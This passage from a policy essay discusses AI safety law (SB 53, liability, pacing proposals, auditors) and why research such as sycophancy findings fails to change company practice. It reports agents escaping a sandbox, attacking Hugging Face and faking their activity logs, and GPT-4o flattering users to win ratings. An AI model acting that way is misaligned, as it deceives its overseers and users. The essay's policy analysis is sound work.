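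The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That could be disputed, because OpenAI had designed the exercise to measure hacking, and the evaluator METR found that agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a different kind of misconduct. A prosecutor who argued this would still have to prove the increase in catastrophic risk.

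Late in the bill's passage, the legislature narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. That spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but it also leaves out near misses, and reports of those are the most likely to help prevent a disaster. The Medicare breach would fall outside the definition for the same reason. KQED points out that nobody in government knows how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

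Even the reports that the law requires go to the state in confidence. The Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor an anonymized summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but it also stops rivals and customers from learning which company had an accident.

There has been little enforcement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, and the chair of the committee that held the August hearing said it was "unclear to date" whether anyone was complying with the law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), pointing out that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's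 suspicions. In terms of the table above, the chance of detection is probably low, though nobody has measured it.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay the people it harms, whereas a fine goes to the state. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find the cheapest way of preventing them, so liability does not require a regulator to decide in advance how much testing is enough.

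The state laws add little to developers' liability. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California dropped liability provisions after the industry lobbied. Private citizens cannot sue under the Illinois law. They can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but they have to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused their loss.

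Victims also have to know whom to sue. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. The Australian government learned about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. Liability therefore depends on disclosure, because a company is unlikely to be held liable if nobody can connect it to the damage.

Liability should work reasonably well when the harm is moderate and the culprit is known, because a developer can afford to compensate, for example, fifteen owners of infected computers. But it works badly for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $150 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $150 million. A $400 million precaution that removed the risk would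 benefit society, but the company would lose money by taking it.

Compulsory insurance would bring part of that distant cost forward, because the company would pay a premium every year. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the company's controls and charge careless companies more. But insurers' money is limited too, as Anthropic warned its investors. American nuclear operators deal with a similar problem by buying insurance and sharing a pool for larger claims, under a law that also limits what they owe. Such a pool would give AI companies a financial interest in each other's safety, but if the law capped their payments, the public would still bear the largest losses.

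### Government review before release

If a model cannot go on sale until it passes a review, enforcement does not depend on catching the company after release. The company gains nothing by skipping the tests, provided that the reviewers notice. The penalty is the lost sales, so it grows with the value of the launch.

The United States moved towards such a system in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and access returned several weeks later. Officials judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and the company had to delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200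 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In October, the legal publication Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

These cases show that the government can hold back a commercially important model, but there is much less evidence on whether the delays made the models safer. Nolan describes the restrictions as having few rules and little transparency, so an outsider cannot tell what a company had to fix, or whether officials would treat a rival the same way. A company that cannot predict the decision also has less reason to invest in meeting the requirements, and may do better to invest in good relations with the officials.

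A review that begins when a model is ready for customers also comes too late for accidents during internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal exercise, and one of the models involved was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Reviewing internal use would cover such cases, but it would require much more access to the company.

### Limits on pace

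Each of these rules penalizes carelessness or holds back a careless release. A limit on pace would reduce the reward for moving fast by making every leading company slow down at once.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

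Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, the economists' name for the two-company game. The statement's signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no developer could slow down alone. This is useful evidence of how people inside the companies see their position, because chief scientists at rival firms have little reason to agree in public that they are stuck, but it doesn't show that a pacing agreement would work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording, so the statement was both a warning from staff and a corporate document.

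In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. In a November essay, he turned this argument into five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026) sets out the duties in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Constantin (2026) lists most of Anthropic's own steps in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

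| Principle | Proposed legal duty | What Anthropic has done itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess each frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes regular Risk Reports |
| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by an agency or a licensed outsider, with government power to block releases and training | Paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |
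| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait before using a much stronger model to improve later ones | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Delayed training its next model from November until at least January |

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the 14 days his own company observes. Competition between companies explains the difference. He describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead, whereas it would lose only a small part by waiting 14. Each would keep roughly its present place if they all waited 90 days.

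For the fifth principle, Amodei had considered limiting the computation that companies spend on research. He now prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). A company could then move faster by making its models safer, whereas a cap on computation would treat careful and careless companies alike. But someone has to decide when a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic's own record shows that this is hard. Parekh observes that the proposals together come close to requiring a licence to train a model.

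OpenAI's leaders also called for shared limits on capability in an essay published the same day. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But the essay included no waiting period, role for government or means of enforcement. In the game, an agreement without enforcement leaves each company with the same reason to rush as before.

### China and downloadable models

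The usual objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If Chinese companies did not wait too, a 90-day wait would equal a quarter to a half of that lead. The real loss would be smaller because researchers could keep using older models during the wait, but waits for several models in a row could add up.

Amodei's reply is to combine domestic rules with stronger controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection of model weights. The argument is coherent, because a country with fewer chips gains less from a rival's pause, but the controls would have to hold for as long as the slowdown lasts. The United States would also be trying to restrain China and reach an agreement with it at the same time. The two governments have set up a hotline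 for reporting AI incidents, but that is far short of letting each inspect the other's data centres.

Rules are harder to enforce on models with downloadable weights. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw two models because customers reached them through the company's servers. But once people have copies of a model's weights, its developer cannot withdraw it, monitor its use or make anyone wait before using it for research. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" and gave this as a reason for stopping short of a full pause. Axios reports that Chinese models with downloadable weights are closing the gap.

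The objection is strong against rules meant to keep an existing capability away from everyone, but weaker against rules for the most advanced models, whose weights developers have mostly kept private. Delaying access to those models still gives people time to repair software and prepare other defences before similar models become freely available.

Some critics think restrictions would reduce safety. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti argues that tight control would leave the technology with an unaccountable monopoly and deprive the public of the knowledge and tools it needs for defence. The monopoly concern applies only weakly to the state laws, because they exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. It applies more to a licence to train, because large companies could spread the cost of applying over billions in sales, and officials would have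 fewer, larger companies to deal with.

### Staff who report problems

Most of these rules depend on facts that only people inside a company can see. SB 53 therefore bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to act. A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

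The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies, and the Assembly committee's analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors. An engineer who trains models and discovers a problem by chance may therefore not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting something illegal, but a dangerous decision can be legal, especially if the company's own framework permits it.

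Illinois also requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of internal reports, and lets covered staff use a state hotline. The summaries make it harder for senior people to claim later that nobody told them. The law has not yet taken effect, so it is unknown whether more employees will come forward.

### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

Outside auditors can look for problems without waiting for an employee to risk speaking up. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices, which covers much more than testing a finished model. Illinois law will require large developers to have a yearly audit from 2028, and includes rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Such audits would go further than those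 in the White House Accord, which has no legal force.

The Hugging Face investigation shows why the terms of an audit matter. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the incident for only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. They could describe in detail what the agents did, but they could not say whether managers had ignored a warning, which a regulator deciding on a penalty would most want to know.

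Embedded evaluators would see more because they would work inside the company and follow training as it happened. Amodei compares them to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and backs that requirement with the threat of large fines. An evaluator invited by the company can lose access if the company changes its mind. Anthropic, for example, can decline to extend its agreement with METR.

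Karpf also asks who would pay evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the company or its investors pay evaluators that much, the evaluators depend on the business they are checking. If someone else pays them a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

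People move between these organisations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, had thirteen writers and several advisers. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one adviser has gone to OpenAI. The field is small, so a state that refused to hire anyone with such connections would struggle to find people who understood the models. A more practical rule would be to require a waiting period before an evaluator can join a company.

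Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a more partisan attack on evaluators' neutrality. The campaign group objects to the political opinions of METR's chief executive, and to METR's work with RAND, which receives more than half its funding from the federal government. It also complains that investors in AI companies support the organisations that assess those companies, which is a real conflict of interest. The other objections describe people's connections and opinions, but don't show that METR has changed or suppressed a finding. The limits that OpenAI set are better evidence of a problem, because they kept specific questions out of the investigation, whatever the investigators' politics.

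One option is to have developers pay for evaluators without choosing them. The Illinois law already makes large developers pay fees and assessments. A state could use such money to hire auditors and assign them to companies, which could not then pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier legislative proposal, would have developers hire at least one qualified independent evaluator themselves. Amodei's November plan comes closer to public control, since government agencies or organisations they license would do the mandatory testing.

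Independent evaluators are of little use if no one has the authority to act on their findings. Examiners had identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed in 2023, but did not make it correct them in time. An embedded evaluator who sees a dangerous training run needs to be able to report it to someone who can stop it. At present that is the company, but under Amodei's plan it would be a government agency acting through a defined procedure.

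### Who writes the rules

If companies help to write the rules, they may write them to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. They can weaken a rule until it costs them nothing, or support a strict rule because it costs their rivals more.

According to the Assembly committee, amendments made to address opponents' concerns removed independent audits from SB 53, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Even the original maximum fine would have equalled only about 80 minutes of Anthropic's recent revenue, so losing the audits probably mattered more than cutting the fine. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared state model as the basis for a national standard. A company might reasonably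 prefer one set of rules to fifty, but it would also have reason to favour a model with low penalties and few inspections.

Karpf accuses Amodei of the strategic kind of capture. He argues that all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly by requiring rivals to adopt practices it already has. He also argues that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. The November essay answers part of this by rejecting self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution" and proposing that the government be able to block Anthropic's own training runs. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and says compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company writing rules purely for its own convenience would be unlikely to ask for any of these.

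The proposals could still favour Anthropic, which leads the field and has more to lose than a follower if companies' positions change. Its own slowdown is also easy to reverse. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. People in the industry can also influence legislators. During his 2026 campaign for Congress, Wiener received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, though OpenAI's leaders had opposed his first safety bill, which would have required yearly audits. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's leaders have called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

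A federal law would have to overcome a possible presidential veto as well as industry opposition. The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass and that they are unlikely to have the votes to override a veto.

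## Why do known research findings fail to change what companies do?

Many research findings never affect a product, even when a company could act on them within weeks. A well-documented example is research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers were measuring sycophancy by 2022, and a year later they had a plausible cause. Developers train chatbots partly by having people choose the better of two answers, then making the model more likely to write answers like the chosen ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined comparisons that Anthropic had collected for this training and found that agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. People also favoured truthful answers, so the data did not simply reward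 flattery. But a developer that relied heavily on what users liked had reason to expect a more agreeable model.

Eighteen months later, on 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

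*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Late in training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

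The company had several chances to notice before the launch.

| Source of warning | What it showed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results | Counted them in favour of launching |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the update | Gave this the most weight |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off | Overruled them |
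| Internal discussion of sycophancy in GPT-4o | Staff had been aware of the risk for a while | Did not ask the expert testers to look for it |
| Research on mirroring and emotional reliance | Work was under way | Had not made it part of the launch process |
| Published rules for the model's behaviour | They discourage sycophancy | Had no launch test to check for it |

OpenAI later said that launching had been "the wrong call", and wrote in its post-mortem that the A/B test lacked the right signals. That may be because the test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and the test.

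By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and early usage had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The update was easy to reverse, but the company had lacked a sycophancy test that could stop a launch.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to publish known limitations even for small updates. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI later added a training reward aimed at sycophancy, which the GPT-5 system card documents.

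### Sycophancy in 2026

Recent models rarely fail the simplest tests for sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used tests like those in the 2023 research, such as whether a model retracts its answer when the user objects. Of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method, 22 produced no sycophantic answers, and the other two produced them 3.3 and 6.7 per cent of the time. The sample was small. The paper concludes that the tests are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between current models.

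Subtler forms of sycophancy persist. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people consulted a chatbot about decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning than if it opposed it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found a similar average slant. It showed no upward trend over time, but companies have not removed it.

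The companies' own tests are harder to judge. A published score shows that a company measured sycophancy, but not that a worse score would have delayed the launch. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, suggested in September that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they use the model (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He was talking about agents that broke out of tests, but OpenAI's evaluations in 2025 had a similar weakness.

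### What companies and universities publish

Sycophancy does most of its harm once people are using a model, and few published papers deal with problems of that kind. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, the researchers classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.

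Company safety research concentrated on pre-deployment topics, mainly alignment and testing, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues estimate that even within testing, only about 15 to 35 per cent of papers dealt substantively with models in use.

They also searched titles and abstracts for eight high-risk topics. For this count, they divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors, which gave totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers on generative AI of all kinds.

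| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Behaviour, including sycophancy, persuasion and addictiveness | 16 | 6 |
| Commercial uses, including advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

These topics made up about 6 per cent of university papers and 4 per cent of company papers. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

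Strauss and colleagues say companies "severely neglect" these risks, and they blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. The numbers support a milder criticism. The 4 per cent is a share of all generative AI research, most of which has nothing to do with safety, and universities, which lack the same commercial incentives, did only slightly better. The count also leaves out system cards and anything a company studied but did not publish. The row on accuracy fits the commercial explanation best, because companies published about twice as often as universities, relative to their total output, on hallucinations and coding errors, which paying customers notice.

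### Outsiders' access to models and data

University researchers cannot easily fill the gap, because the companies hold most of the evidence. Developers have their users' conversations, incident reports and internal test results. Outsiders mostly work from press reports, old or heavily summarised chat data, and their own experiments on public models.

Those experiments may not match what users see. Researchers often test a model through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses, whereas most people use the chat interface, which can have extra instructions and safeguards. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two using posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the results differed. A company can therefore object, sometimes fairly, that an outside finding does not apply to its product.

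Outsiders have even less access to models that a company has not released. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) notes that METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack but could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either.

In spring 2026, Anthropic tried a partial remedy by letting METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford run their own studies on roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other say in the findings. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of the conversations, although earlier research had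 suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

Outside researchers in the pilot could not refine their questions over several weeks, as Anthropic's own staff do, because each new set of results needed a privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that leans towards casual and creative use. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, and nobody could read the conversations to check. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive and has not decided whether it can expand it. It believes the pilot's studies were the first independent ones that outsiders had published on an AI company's own usage data.

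OpenAI had the model, the conversations and the test users, so poor access did not cause the GPT-4o episode. An outside tester with early access might have spotted the problem, but that would have helped only if OpenAI had taken the tester more seriously than it took its own experts.

### Results that arrive too late

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, or about one every ten weeks. Few academic studies go from design to publication that quickly, so a paper often describes a version the company has already replaced. The company's staff can then say, without having checked, that the new version is better.

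Some findings last longer than others. A score for one version of a model goes out of date when the next version appears, and *Narration-of-Thought* suggests that whole tests can stop being useful within three years. A finding about a training method stays relevant as long as developers use the method. The 2023 research on preferences concerned a training method and was still relevant when OpenAI started training on thumbs-up ratings, so outdated research does not explain the GPT-4o failure.

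### Nobody's job

OpenAI had staff who worried about sycophancy, researchers working on related problems and a written rule against it. By its own account, it had no process for turning the concerns, research or rule into a test that could stop a release. A warning that the model could help someone build a weapon would have had a route to the people deciding on the launch, but the only warning they got about sycophancy was a few testers' impressions.

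Acting on a finding can also cost a company more than testing for it. A bad result on a sycophancy test would have meant withholding an update that seemed popular with users, who could easily switch to a competitor. Withholding it may have cost less than it seemed. Conlon and Schwardmann also gave some people a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic than usual. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and weaker evidence suggested they were less willing to use it again. Even if a little flattery pleases people, a company may not need to keep adding more to compete.

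Strauss and colleagues suggest that legal risk also gives companies a reason not to share detailed records of how people use their models with researchers. These records can reveal bias or manipulation, and a plaintiff could use them in court. Strauss and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour that would protect companies that share such records and the researchers who study them.

Safety projects also compete with each other for resources. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of a research goal called "Moonshot R&D" from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for another safety goal, which it expected to bring greater benefits. People outside a company can mistake this kind of delay for neglect.

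### Research that a developer can use

Some research goes unused because no decision depends on the answer. In 2025 Anthropic's alignment researchers published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, after outsiders had often asked what work developers would find useful. Several items are tied to a choice the company expects to face. One is the question of what would justify widely releasing a model that could do great harm but behaves well in the laboratory. Another is the need for better tests of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Most existing tests check whether the model answers a forbidden question, but Anthropic wants to know whether the answer would actually help someone cause harm.

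The list does not commit Anthropic to using any of the results. It is presented as a "tasting menu" and says the company lacks the capacity to work on many of the topics itself. It also focuses on catastrophic risks, so it is a poor guide to what would interest the people who run ChatGPT's personality updates.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked a wider group of experts to rate 105 technical topics from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability meant that spending $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The survey ranked the topics by the product of their two average ratings.

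| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 to 4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Understanding how models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3 to 4 |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
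| Controlling who can access a model | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and each rated a few topics, so the ranking depends heavily on individual ratings. If one of the three people who rated the top topic's importance had given it a 3 instead of a 5, the topic would have fallen to sixth. The survey also had no question about which topics were neglected, and companies already work on several of the highest-ranked ones. It covered no governance or sociotechnical research.

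The low tractability scores may be better evidence about adoption than the ranking is. Many of the topics that experts considered important but hard to advance with $10 million are security engineering problems. If a university group publishes a better method for protecting model weights, the company still has to install it.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has recently become more closely tied to companies' decisions. Anthropic's team used to concentrate on fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into parts that people can understand. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read it may miss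 more. Another is that the company has to explain incidents such as its models' break-ins, and the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Henry searched METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's 51-page one, and found no mention of interpretability in either. In its 2025 list, Anthropic said that monitors based on a model's internal activity were not yet reliable enough for use in products. It has made some progress since then. According to Lindsey, the company now runs monitors in production that are built on tools that translate this activity into text, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

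Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team's leader, Neel Nanda, gave an example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic had been studying whether a Claude model could tell when it was being tested. Steering, a simple method that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, worked better than more complicated techniques.

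Research with an 18-month deadline is more likely to affect a product, but leaves less time for questions that take longer. The survey's experts gave the highest possible importance score to understanding how models reason, but doubted that $10 million and two years would achieve much. If trusting much stronger models turns out to require a full explanation of how they reason, it will be a problem that two of the best-equipped teams have made finding that explanation a lower priority.

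### A safeguard that companies adopted

Anthropic's research on classifiers that filter out material on chemical and biological weapons did reach its products. The company's safety framework already called for stronger protection, so it had a decision to make that depended on the research. Its own staff did the work and could test the filters on its latest models. The filters also run alongside the model, so the company can adapt them for the next release, whereas reducing sycophancy requires changing the model's own behavior.

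A company can also recognise success more easily with weapons filters than with sycophancy. A tester either gets past a filter or does not. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find weaknesses in its filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to report them through its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. Sycophancy is harder to score because a model should often agree with the user.

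Anthropic does not seem to have needed a large published literature to start using filters. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their sample, which ends two months before Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards. The filters mattered to a decision and were affordable, and most customers never ask for help with a weapon.

Even so, companies that use a safeguard in a product don't always use it elsewhere. OpenAI ran the exercise behind the Hugging Face attack with safeguards "intentionally not enabled", as Gioino reports, and Anthropic did the same in the tests that led to its models' break-ins. There can be a good reason for this, since a filter would hide what the model can do. But OpenAI concluded, in a report that Henry quotes, that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

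### When it is right to wait

Some findings deserve a slow response because they are wrong, or because they hold only for the models and data the researchers used. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie coded the papers alone and is proposing standards that would require independent checks. A new paper cannot cite a later replication of itself, so the result shows that outside checks before publication are uncommon, but not how many findings would fail one.

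Research on sycophancy has needed correction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the 2023 explanation using three human preference datasets. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A company that had responded to the 2023 paper by penalising all agreement would have taught its model to contradict users who were right.

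Experts can also be wrong about the harm. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on a decision, then let some of them consult a chatbot before choosing. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent expected the advice to push people with opposite leanings further apart. Instead, it brought them closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. An extra-sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect, but still did not leave people further apart than those who had no chatbot. People probably learned something useful from the advice and discounted the flattery. These were short conversations about set tasks, so the result may not apply to someone in distress who talks to a chatbot every night, which is closer to what worried OpenAI.

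These results justify caution about expensive changes to training, but they do little to justify not testing. From 2023 onwards, OpenAI could have tested whether each update flattered people more than the previous version, without knowing why models flatter people or how much harm it does. Its own rules already discouraged the behaviour. If the research had later proved wrong, the company would have lost little more than the cost of testing.

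## Why does so little AI safety research reach law?

Most research on any subject never leads to a law. OpenAI could have added a sycophancy test without anyone's permission, but a law requiring one would need approval from two legislative chambers and an executive.

### Counting citations and bills

Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, searched for 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 in the reference lists of policy documents from Overton, a database that covers governments, think tanks and international bodies. By June 2020, 3.9 per cent of the publications had at least one policy citation.

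| Field | Share with a policy citation |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.34% |
| Life and earth sciences | 5.96% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.72% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.93% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.62% |

*How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) used a different index of publications and estimated the overall share at nearly 5 per cent.

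The figure for computer science is low partly because of how computer scientists publish. Policy documents cited about 8 per cent of review articles and 4.4 per cent of ordinary journal articles, but only 0.4 per cent of conference papers, and AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. The count also left out papers without a DOI, a permanent identifier that many machine learning papers lack. Most AI safety research is newer than 2019, so the figure is only a rough guide to it.

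Most policy documents cite no research of any kind. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, found that 7.7 per cent of 17.5 million documents in the same database cited any scholarly work.

Few AI bills become law. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, scanned the official records of 82,967 bills from the six US Congresses since 2015. The titles of 558 matched a search for AI, and 14 of those became law, or about one in 40. Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills introduced, so bills on other subjects do little better. A title search misses AI provisions inside larger bills, such as the yearly defence act, and includes bills that promote AI. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a list of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of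 which aim to reduce harm.

Le and colleagues also asked language models to predict the fate of 99 bills from several governments. Given only a bill's text, the models scored 80 per cent, the average of their accuracy on adopted bills and on failed bills. A rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress scored 86 per cent. The sample was small, and the researchers kept incomplete records of how they chose bills for some of the tests. But the result fits what has happened with AI in the US, where California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws and Congress has not.

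### Why a citation is a poor measure of influence

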